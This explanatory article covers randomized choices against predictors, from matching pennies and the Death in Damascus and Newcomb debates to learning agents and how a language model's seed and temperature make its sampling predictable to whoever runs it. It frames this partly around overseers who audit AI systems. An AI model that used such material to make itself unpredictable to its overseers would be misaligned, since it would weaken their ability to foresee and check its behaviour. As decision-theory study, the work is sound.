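# Randomized choices against predictors and overseers that can model the randomness

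## What a predictor can know about a random choice

In game theory, a mixed strategy chooses among several actions with set probabilities, while a pure strategy always picks the same action in a given situation. A footballer who sends 60% of penalty kicks to the left and 40% to the right follows a mixed strategy. People usually mix because an opponent benefits from guessing their action correctly. A goalkeeper who knows where the ball is going saves more penalties, and a smuggler who knows which road the police will watch takes another one.

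In the classic examples, the guesser is another person, who can at best learn the probabilities. An AI system is a program, and Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that others can sometimes predict a program by reading its source code or running a copy. A predictor who can do this may learn more than the probabilities, and whether the agent still gains from randomizing depends on what the predictor has learned.

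An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, including the probability it gives each action. The *draw* is the action that comes up on one occasion. A *predictor* is any person or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. An *overseer* is a person or system that tests, monitors or audits an AI system, and overseers often have to act as predictors.

### Matching pennies

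Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a player gains by guessing the other's choice. Alice and Bob each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins show the same side, Alice wins a dollar from Bob; if they differ, Bob wins a dollar from Alice.

*Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) works out how much Bob can win from Alice if he knows the probability p that she shows tails. Bob wins when the coins differ and loses when they match. If p is below one half, he shows tails and averages 1 − 2p a round. If p is above one half, he shows heads and averages 2p − 1. At a dollar a round, he therefore wins an average of 20 cents if Alice shows tails 60% of the time, and 2 cents if she shows tails 51% of the time. Both formulas give zero only at p = 1/2. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) shows that each player then wins half the time, whatever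 odds Bob picks for his own coin.

A *best response* is the action that does best against a given strategy of the other player, such as Bob's choice of heads when Alice leans towards tails. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the players choose, the loser would have won by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players mix 50:50. A policy is *exploitable* if an informed opponent can earn more against it than the equilibrium payoff, so in this game every policy except the even mix is exploitable.

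Alice can tell Bob her 50:50 odds without losing anything. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same holds in every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game). Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that the best average result one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold that player, and that each has a mixed strategy that achieves it. Game theorists call this number the *value* of the game, which is zero in matching pennies.

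Randomizing protects an agent only at the right odds, which need not be even. Theorem of the Day uses a colour-matching game with unequal stakes. With one choice of stakes, Alice wins 4 points if she and Bob pick the same colour, loses 6 if she picks red and he picks blue, and loses 2 if she picks blue and he picks red. Her best strategy is to pick red with probability 3/8. That earns her an average of a quarter of a point a round whichever colour Bob picks, so again she loses nothing by telling him the odds. If she tossed a fair coin instead, Bob could pick blue every time and win an average of one point a round from her.

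Mixing evenly in matching pennies protects Alice, but it also keeps her from profiting from Bob's mistakes. Her even mix alone gives Bob no reason to randomize, because every policy earns him zero on average against it. His reason to randomize is that Alice might be watching for a pattern and would stop tossing her coin once she found one. Pavlovic and colleagues stress that it is easy to avoid losing at matching pennies, but it can be arbitrarily hard to notice every chance to win.

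### The odds, the draw and the fact of randomizing

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between knowing the odds of a random choice and knowing the draw. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob sends a program, Uniform-bot, which plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each, and that Alice may analyse it before she plays. If she learns only the odds, the analysis doesn't help her, because any move she makes wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third. If she learns which move Uniform-bot is about to draw, she wins every round, even though the program and its odds are the same.

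Bob could also get those odds by picking at random among three programs: one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. For many purposes this is equivalent to randomizing the move itself. Osborne describes two pictures of a mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, one in which every player tosses a coin and another in which half the population always shows heads and half always shows tails. The two are equivalent against an opponent drawn at random from the population, but not once Alice can examine the particular program she faces. If that program always plays rock, she can work out its move without predicting a random number. A random choice made before the inspection therefore doesn't protect Bob.

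A predictor can also know less than in either of these cases. It may know nothing about the agent, or only whether the agent will randomize, but not the odds or the result. The table gives the average amount per round that Bob can secure at matching pennies against three different Alices, before he has seen them play.

| What Bob knows | Alice always shows heads | Alice shows heads 60% of the time | Alice shows heads 50% of the time |
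|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only whether Alice randomizes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The odds | $1 | $0.20 | $0 |
| The draw | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The zeros in the first two rows are what Bob gets by tossing a fair coin. If he knows only that Alice does not randomize, he gains nothing in the first round, but after seeing her coin once he can predict it in every later round. In other settings, knowing whether an agent randomizes can matter a great deal from the start. For example, a teacher who gives no marks to pupils who answer by tossing a coin does not need to know how the coin landed. When the predictor can penalize randomizing itself, an agent that randomizes may do worse than a perfectly predictable one, and choosing the right odds does not help.

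### Four ways to be a better predictor

A predictor can be stronger on at least four different scales, though people often speak as if there were only one. The scales concern different parts of what the agent would like to hide.

Bob can estimate Alice's odds more accurately by watching her play more rounds, but the error in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. He needs something like a hundred rounds to tell a 60:40 coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence, and about ten thousand for a 51:49 coin. Alice can therefore have a small bias for a long time before Bob has enough data to detect it.

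How well an opponent can predict an agent also depends on the opponent's computing power. An agent can show heads exactly half the time and still be easy to beat, for example by alternating heads and tails. Counting pairs exposes the alternation, since heads never follows heads. (Even professional tennis players switch sides too often.) Pavlovic and colleagues give a harder case, the string made by writing out the whole numbers in binary one after another. In the long run it contains every block of a given length equally often, so it passes all the frequency tests. Yet a one-line program prints it, and anyone who thinks of that program can predict every digit to come. In their account, a pattern is anything that lets a shorter description reproduce the play, so an opponent who can try more programs can find more patterns. The output of a pseudorandom generator, the kind of program from which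 most computers get their "random" numbers, can be predicted in the same way. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin independently each time, a longer record or a faster computer doesn't help Bob predict the next toss.

A predictor with access to the agent's code can learn the odds without observing the agent's choices. It can read them from the code or estimate them by running a copy many times. If the program takes no randomness from outside, one run of the copy gives the action. If the program does use random numbers from a generator, the predictor also needs the *seed*, the starting number from which the generator produces its whole sequence, to know the draw. A hardware device that takes its numbers from physical noise has no seed, so even a predictor with complete knowledge of the code knows only the odds.

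### How a language model draws its words

At present, this matters most for language models, which choose at random all the time. A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into two stages. First the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then a sampling algorithm uses the scores to choose one token.

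The *temperature* controls how a model's token scores become probabilities. In the standard formula, given in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), a token with score l has a probability proportional to e^(l/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model must write "heads" or "tails", and "heads" scores one point higher. The model writes "heads" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely. Close to zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, at least in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) cautions.

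Temperature changes the probability of each token, and given those probabilities, the seed determines which token is picked. In most current software, the sampler multiplies a random number by the temperature for each token, adds the result to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who starts the generator from the same seed gets the same random numbers, and therefore the same token if the scores are also the same.

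An ordinary user has neither the seed nor the scores, and can estimate the odds only by asking the same question many times. Some services report a probability for each token, but this is usually the temperature-1 figure, whatever temperature the sampler used. In the example above, a user might see 73% when the model was sampling at 88%. Users also can't always control the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a seed setting, but promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response.

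A model is almost deterministic to someone who has its weights (the numbers that training produced), its software and the seed. Some uncertainty remains because rounding in the arithmetic can vary with the hardware and with how busy a server is. Engineers can remove that too. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs that matched exactly with the seed fixed and the same type of chip. The company that runs a model can therefore calculate an answer that is random to the user.

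### Timing and interests

Information helps a predictor only if it can still act on it. In a *commitment game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, chooses a policy first, and the other, the follower, sees that policy before responding. If the policy is random, the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to 50:50 still breaks even on average, while one who commits to heads loses a dollar every round. If the follower could see how the leader's coin landed before responding, the leader would lose every round at any odds. A predictor that has to move before the toss can do equally well only if it can foresee the result, for example by having the seed.

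Matching pennies is also special because every dollar Alice wins is a dollar Bob loses, so each wants to stay unpredictable. In many other situations, an agent would rather be understood, as when someone asking for a loan gains by making it obvious that he will repay. Kovařík and colleagues note that a program's owner may obscure its design when facing an adversary, but may make it easier to analyse, or even help pay for the analysis, when seeking trust. Chance can get in the way of that trust, because a lender who sees that the borrower will probably repay still doesn't know that he will.

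How much an agent gains or loses by randomizing depends on what the predictor knows, whether it acts before or after the draw, and whether its interests oppose the agent's. The predictor may know nothing, only that the agent randomizes, the odds, or the result of the draw.

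## Death in Damascus: paying for a coin that the predictor cannot foresee

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man had expected Death to look for him in Damascus. That was the reason for the surprise, Death explains: he knew that he was to find the man in Aleppo. (The story is older than the paper. The web page *Death in Damascus* mentions a version in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*.)

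The traveller knows that Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks in advance from very reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book lists the city he is in at the stated time. He also knows that the book already has an appointment for him tomorrow, and he must decide whether to stay or go. In effect, he is playing matching pennies for his life against an opponent who has already put down his coin and nearly always guesses right.

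Philosophers disagree about how to value the traveller's options. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The two can differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* gives the example of an umbrella: rain is more likely on days when people carry one, but carrying one doesn't cause rain. Similarly, the traveller's choice is excellent evidence of which city is in the book, but it can't change the entry.

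### The coin for sale

Arif Ahmed added a third option in "Dicing with Death" (2014). The traveller can pay a small fee to have his destination set by a fair coin, with Aleppo for heads and Damascus for tails. Death can foresee whether he will pay for the toss, but not how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the fee be d.

An EDT agent values each act by what he should expect if he performs it. If he stays, Death is almost certainly in Damascus, and if he flees, Death is almost certainly in Aleppo, so either act is worth about 0. The coin gives him an even chance of missing Death, wherever Death is, so it is worth 5 − d. He buys it at any price below 5, half the value of his life.

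A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. Let x be his probability that Death is in Damascus. The options are then worth:

- going to Aleppo: 10x
- staying in Damascus: 10(1 − x)
- buying the coin: 5 − d

The values of Aleppo and Damascus always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin is worth less than 5. If x is 0.7, Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 3, and if x is 0.5, both are worth 5. A CDT agent therefore never buys the coin, whatever he believes about Death and however small the fee.

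Ahmed takes this as a counterexample to CDT. A traveller who refuses the coin is almost sure to die, while one who buys it has an even chance of living, and both know this in advance. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares suppose that a life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Under CDT, buying the coin is then worth $499 and going to the better city is worth at least $500, so the agent refuses the coin, saving $1 but giving up an even chance of living. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even firm defenders of CDT would refuse the coin if they were really in Damascus.

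Lu accepts the arithmetic but points out that the argument also needs the premises that buying the coin is the only rational choice and that a correct decision theory must recommend it. Most replies to Ahmed attack the first premise, beginning with what a CDT agent would do instead of buying.

### Deliberation that ends in indecision

The calculation above does not determine x, but the traveller's own thinking affects it. If he notices that he is inclined to stay, he should expect Death to be in Damascus, which is a reason to leave. Once he is inclined to leave, he has a similar reason to stay.

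Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. The agent starts with some probability of ending up with each act, works out how good the acts look in the light of those probabilities, shifts a little towards the better-looking ones, and repeats. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives one of Skyrms's rules. For each act, take the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of the agent's current mixture of inclinations, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The act's new probability is

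(k × old probability + its excess) / (k + the sum of all the excesses),

where k measures how cautiously the agent moves.

Leave out the coin and suppose that the traveller is 60% inclined to stay and that k is 10. He then puts the probability of Death being in Damascus at 0.6, so Aleppo is worth 6, Damascus 4, and the mixture 4.8. Because Aleppo exceeds the mixture by 1.2, the rule lowers his probability of staying to 6/11.2, or about 54%. The next two rounds lower it to 52% and then 51%, and it keeps approaching one half. Skyrms proves convergence results for Death in Damascus in appendices to a chapter by Harper in the collection *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022).

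The process stops at one half, the *deliberational equilibrium*, because both cities are then worth 5 to him. Offering him the coin doesn't change this, since the coin is worth only 5 − d.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do when he gets there. Harper says the agent has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device" and, if forced to act, will carry out a 50:50 mixed strategy without needing a coin. James Joyce holds that the agent may pick either city. Levinstein and Soares read Frank Arntzenius as holding that the theory settles only what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation and leaves open what he should do.

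If Harper is right and Death can't foresee how the CDT agent's indecision resolves, the indecision already serves as a free coin, and the agent has no reason to buy another.

### Four kinds of Death

Wolfgang Schwarz builds his reply to Ahmed, a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, on this point. Ahmed assumes that Death can't foresee the merchant's coin but can foresee whatever breaks the tie in an undecided mind. Schwarz goes through all four combinations of whether Death can foresee the coin and whether Death can foresee the tie-breaker. The table shows how much an agent who follows each theory gets on average, if a CDT agent stays undecided until something breaks the tie.

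| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d | CDT, by the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 | CDT, by 5 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d | EDT, by 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Neither |

When Death can foresee neither the coin nor the outcome of an agent's indecision, the EDT agent pays for the coin, while the CDT agent's indecision gives him the same protection free. When Death can foresee only the coin, buying it is useless. The EDT agent then has no reason to prefer either city, so he settles on one and dies there. The CDT agent can't settle, so he escapes half the time. Schwarz concludes that these two cases count against EDT, while only one of the four cases counts against CDT.

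That score depends on what counts as an option. The EDT agent loses the first two cases because his only options are Aleppo, Damascus and the merchant's coin. If he could also decide to toss a coin in his head, he would value that at 5 whenever Death couldn't foresee the result, and he would do as well as the CDT agent. Schwarz's comparison still shows that Ahmed's argument works only if Death foresees the tie-break but not the coin.

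### Ratifiable choices

Harper defines an act as *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent chooses it, no alternative has a higher causal value. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it to deal with choices that are evidence about the world but don't affect it. Harper holds that a rational agent who has ratifiable options chooses only among them, and he accepts that CDT gives no recommendation when there are none.

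Neither city passes the test. If the traveller knows that he will stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so leaving is worth 10 to him and staying is worth nothing. If he knows that he will leave, staying is worth 10. The merchant's coin also fails, but by a smaller margin. A traveller who knows that he will buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, because Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Going straight to Aleppo is therefore worth 5 to him, and buying the coin is worth only 5 − d.

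That leaves a free mixture of the two cities. Suppose Death knows the odds the traveller uses but not which city the draw selects. As in matching pennies, if the traveller favours one city, Death goes there and the traveller then prefers the other, so only an even mixture can be ratifiable. If Death is then equally likely to be in each city, the traveller gets 5 on average from staying, leaving or mixing. Harper treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game and states that his Death can foresee which mixed strategy the agent chooses but not its outcome.

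In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that the solution fails against a Death who foresees the draw. Arntzenius and others value a mixed act by averaging the values of its parts. By this method, if staying and leaving are each worth 5, a 50:50 mixture is also worth 5. Plommer argues that this average is wrong when the draw is correlated with the state of the world, and illustrates this with a bet on pets.

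An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether they will be cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes that you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. You are certain to lose $100 under this rule, because the brothers are the same species. Averaging the values of the two bets would give $0 instead, since each is worth $0 on its own and you are equally likely to make either.

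A mixed act works like the friend's bet if the predictor can foresee the draw. Plommer imagines a game show in which the host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant will leave closed, and box A comes with an extra $10. By the averaging method, the contestant should open A with probability 11/20, and the mixture is worth $55. But because the host foresees the draw, the contestant never finds the $100. He wins only the extra $10, 11/20 of the time, so the mixture is worth $5.50. Opening either box outright still looks worth $55 to him, and he would regret having mixed.

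Plommer thinks the original story has to involve this stronger kind of predictor, because the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death, and a Death who knew only the odds would miss half of the people who tossed a coin. Harper's assumption is easier to defend if the story is about a very good judge of character. The disagreement is partly about how to read a fable, but it also shows that mixed strategies can defend CDT only when the predictor cannot foresee the result of the draw.

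### When only the coin is hidden

In Ahmed's version, Death can't foresee the coin but can foresee how a tie will break, so indecision no longer protects the CDT agent. Suppose the agent leans equally towards both cities. The usual average values his indecision at 5, but its actual value is 0 because Death knows how the tie will break. Schwarz argues that a careful CDT agent would take this into account, so staying, leaving and buying the coin would all look better to him than remaining undecided, which means indecision isn't an equilibrium.

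No act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable, because some other option always looks better than the one the traveller has settled on. However he mixes his three options, he can expect at most 5 − d, since he survives only if he ends up using the coin, and then only half the time. But wherever he thinks Death is, he expects 5 or more from going to at least one of the cities.

Joyce (2009) explains why the game-theoretic guarantee of a ratifiable mixed act can fail outside ordinary games. If the draw is independent of the state and choosing to randomize doesn't change the probabilities of the states, the value of the mixture lies between the values of its parts, so one part is better than the mixture unless the parts tie. Joyce also mentions the practical difficulty that people can often go back on a random choice. A traveller might buy the toss, see heads and stay in Damascus anyway, and if Death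 foresaw this, he would be waiting there.

Schwarz finds the lack of an equilibrium awkward but not absurd, and he tests the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the traveller must give up his arms to toss it. An EDT agent would still toss it if life without arms is good enough. But a traveller who is confident that he will toss the coin should also believe that Death chose a city without knowing where he would go. If so, he could walk straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin partly because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that going straight to either city is not.

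Schwarz leaves open what a causal theorist should conclude. One could say that every choice is wrong here, which seems odd, or that decision theory has no advice to give, or one could add a rule for choosing among options that are not equilibria. Schwarz suggests ranking these options by what the agent can expect from each, given that he has settled on it. The cities and the state of indecision are then worth 0 and the coin is worth 5 − d, so buying the coin ranks first. This is the answer that Ahmed wanted, but CDT gives it only because of the added rule.

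Plommer concludes instead that if no option is ratifiable, ratifiability can't be a requirement of rationality, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He tentatively sides with Joyce, who holds that the agent should bring his beliefs into equilibrium and may then choose either city. In Ahmed's case, an agent who follows this advice still doesn't buy the coin, and he dies.

Levinstein and Soares think CDT mishandles the link between agent and predictor. Their alternative, *functional decision theory*, has agents ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output. Death's forecast depends on that procedure, so it would have been different too. Each city is then worth nothing, so the traveller buys the coin. Unlike EDT, the theory ignores correlations that don't arise from the decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares admit that it needs an account of what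 would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and that nobody has a complete one.

### Could Death really do this?

Other defenders of CDT deny that the hard case makes sense. Lu asks how Death could foresee the outcome of the traveller's deliberation when the traveller himself can't, and considers two explanations. Death might extrapolate from the traveller's past, but a first meeting with Death is a new situation, and even a man who has gone to Aleppo every Monday may not go this time. Or Death might simulate the traveller's thinking, but Lu argues that the simulation would end in the same 50:50 indecision.

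The argument about simulation rests on a confusion between what looks random to the agent and what is random to everybody. If the traveller were a program that broke ties with a pseudorandom generator, a predictor with its code and seed could simulate the tie-break and learn the result, but still could not foresee a coin driven by physical noise. Death could therefore foresee the tie-break but not the merchant's coin, at least when the traveller is a machine.

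Lu also grants Death his powers for the sake of argument and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of his kick but leaves a small scar on his hand. One goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles and face during the run-up. Using the gadget at the last instant makes that information useless and raises the chance of scoring to one half, so CDT recommends it. The other goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would scar this kicker without improving his chance of scoring, and that Ahmed's case seems to favour the coin only because people picture the goalkeeper who is still watching.

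The comparison helps explain the intuition, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut but can't foresee the gadget, kickers who use it will score about half the time and the others about 1% of the time. Lu concedes the equivalent point about Damascus. He writes that causal decision theorists will fare badly there, but that the situation puts them at a disadvantage and rationality requires only that they do as well as they can in it. Defenders of CDT say the same about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for leaving money behind.

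### Agents that learn what to do

A learning agent can try actions and repeat those that bring the most reward, without taking a side in this dispute. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such agents when they face a predictor many times. The agents use *value-based reinforcement learning*, which means they estimate the reward that each action brings, update the estimates from experience, and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The theory behind these methods normally assumes that rewards depend on the agent's actions, but Bell and colleagues let them depend on its policy as well.

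In this version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. This would happen if Death ran a copy of the agent once, with fresh random numbers, and went wherever the copy went. The agent survives if it and Death are in different cities. If it stays in Damascus with probability p, its average reward is 20p(1 − p), which is 0 for either pure strategy and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 1/2.

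Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the policy ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate once the policy settles, and that the probability that it takes an action it does not estimate to be among the best shrinks to zero. If the agent settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would come to reflect the difference and it would move away from that policy. A ratifiable policy exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment.

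A learner can find the right odds in an uneven version of the story, where an agent that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0 and the other rewards stay the same. Let a be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo. Going to Aleppo earns an average of 5a + 10(1 − a), or 10 − 5a, and staying in Damascus earns an average of 10a. The two are equal when a is 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time.

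Going to Aleppo with probability a = 2/3 is also the best policy. The average reward over both cities is 20a − 15a², which peaks there at about 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo and 0 for always staying in Damascus. An agent that learns from these rewards also moves toward this policy. At a = 0.8, for instance, Aleppo brings 6 and Damascus 8, so an agent that goes to Aleppo too often learns to stay more.

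Whether a learning agent reaches the two-thirds mixture depends on how it turns reward estimates into choices. Bell and colleagues tested *softmax* agents, which choose actions with the temperature formula that language models use to choose tokens, but with estimated rewards in place of token scores. They lowered the temperature over time and ran the task at least 20,000 times for each cooling schedule. The agents reliably reached the mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough.

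An *epsilon-greedy* agent can't reach it. This common type of learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise explores at random, so with two actions it always strongly favours one. In the original Death in Damascus, an agent that chooses one city with 99% probability averages about 0.2 instead of 5. The city it favours may keep changing, but Death knows the agent's current odds each time.

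Bell and colleagues proved that even softmax agents can fail to settle on a policy. They constructed a task with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Near that mixture, the rewards push the learner away from it, and the policy of a slowly cooling softmax agent almost surely never settles. They saw similar behaviour in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. Epsilon-greedy agents in that game drifted from one move to another in longer and longer cycles. The evidence for that game is simulations and a conjecture, with no proof.

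In all these tasks Death knows the policy but not the draw, and randomizing costs nothing, so the agents never face Ahmed's choice. That would change if Death foresaw the agent's own draws. Bell and colleagues note that when a predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the task becomes an ordinary one in which each action has its own average reward. In Ahmed's story, those averages would be 0 for either city and 5 − d for the coin. A value-based learner would learn by trial and error to buy the coin, as an EDT agent does. It estimates each action's value only from how that action has turned out, so it doesn't consider, as a causal theorist would, that the other city would have been safe.

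### Agents that compare whole policies

An agent can avoid the problem of settling down if it scores policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that have no good basis for assigning probabilities to some of their hypotheses. The agent calculates a policy's expected reward under each of these hypotheses, scores the policy by the lowest result, and picks the policy with the highest score. The candidates include policies that randomize.

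The main test with a predictor was Newcomb's problem, in which the agent gets $10 if the predictor expects it to leave $1 behind. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent left the dollar when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and took it when the predictor was less accurate, which is the best policy for these payoffs. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also behaves optimally in the even and uneven versions of Death in Damascus. In the uneven version, an agent that compares policies has to find the maximum of 20a − 15a².

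Aryal and colleagues gave these agents the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the agents succeeded by choosing among policies, without any learning. Their learning experiments used a task without a predictor, in which the higher-reward option of two might carry a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When the risk was usually present, the infra-Bayesian agent typically ended 9.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with about 610 for a conventional Bayesian agent that wrongly thought the risk was rare. When the risk was rare, a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs fell short by only 0.4 points, while the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 because of its caution.

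## Newcomb's boxes and the Adversarial Offer: when the predictor penalizes randomizing

A traveller in Damascus gains by tossing a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. A predictor can remove that gain by treating people who randomize worse than everyone else. The best-known example is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

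A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Before the player chose, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left the box empty. EDT recommends one-boxing, because a player who one-boxes can expect to find the million. CDT recommends two-boxing, because the contents are already fixed and also taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

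Nozick dealt with coins in a note. If the predictor expects the player to randomize consciously, it leaves the opaque box empty.

### Three rules for filling the box

Suppose the player one-boxes with probability p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. Under Nozick's rule, if the predictor always recognizes mixing, the player loses the million. He then gets $1,000 if he takes both boxes and nothing if he takes one, for an average of $1,000(1 − p), which is less than the $1,000 he would get by always taking both.

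The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, considers a predictor that copies the player's odds. A student had asked why a coin doesn't get rid of the paradox, and Aaronson replied by supposing that the predictor fills the box with the same probability p. Death matched the learning agents' odds in the same way. Here the player's average is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

Raising p by one percentage point adds an average of $10,000 from the opaque box and loses $10 from the transparent one, so the player does best at p = 1. Aaronson concludes that randomness doesn't change the paradox. The average payoff is the same if the predictor can foresee the result of the draw, because the player then gets $1 million when the draw is one box and $1,000 when it is two.

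The copying rule also works for a less accurate predictor. In Aryal and colleagues' model, a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The average payoff is still a straight line in p, so one of the pure strategies is always at least as good as any mixture. With Nozick's amounts, the payoff increases with p when α exceeds 0.5005, which favours one-boxing.

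A predictor that knows the odds could instead fill the box whenever p is greater than one half. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) mentions a nearly identical standard for a correct forecast. Above one half, the player averages $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p), which falls as p rises. He should therefore one-box only slightly more than half the time, which earns him nearly $1,000,500 on average.

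| Chance of one-boxing | Nozick's rule | Box filled with probability p | Box filled if p is over one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 51% | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 90% | $100 | $900,100 | $1,000,100 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A causal theorist can't use the threshold. As Neal notes, a player who has settled on his odds can deduce what the predictor forecast. At 51%, he knows that the million is in the opaque box, so under CDT he should then take both boxes every time, but a player who always takes both finds the opaque box empty.

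Neal also considers a case between copying the odds and applying a threshold. The predictor runs three copies of the player, each with its own random numbers, and predicts the choice that most of them make. At least two copies one-box with probability 3p² (1 − p) + p³. If p is just below 1, the player sometimes gets the extra $1,000, while two or more copies almost never two-box. The best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than certain one-boxing. With more copies, the majority choice is a more reliable sign of whether p is above one half, and the possible gain from mixing rises towards $500.

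### The Adversarial Offer

Two-boxers can explain why they end up with less money in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor never gave them a chance at the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where that excuse fails because the agent could have walked away without losing anything.

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 has money in it, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and she and the buyer both know this. For now, the buyer has no random device whose output she can't predict.

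Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time. On average he gets back 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, for his dollar, a loss of 25 cents. Under EDT, he should therefore buy nothing.

Under CDT, the buyer treats the boxes' contents as fixed and estimates how likely each box is to be full, without counting his purchase as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1, B2 or nothing. Then B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents after paying for it and, according to CDT, should buy it.

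For instance, he might think it 50% likely that she expected him to buy B1, 30% likely that she expected him to buy B2, and 20% likely that she expected him to buy neither. He then thinks B2 is full with probability 0.7 and values the purchase at $1.10. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he buys even though he can foresee this regret.

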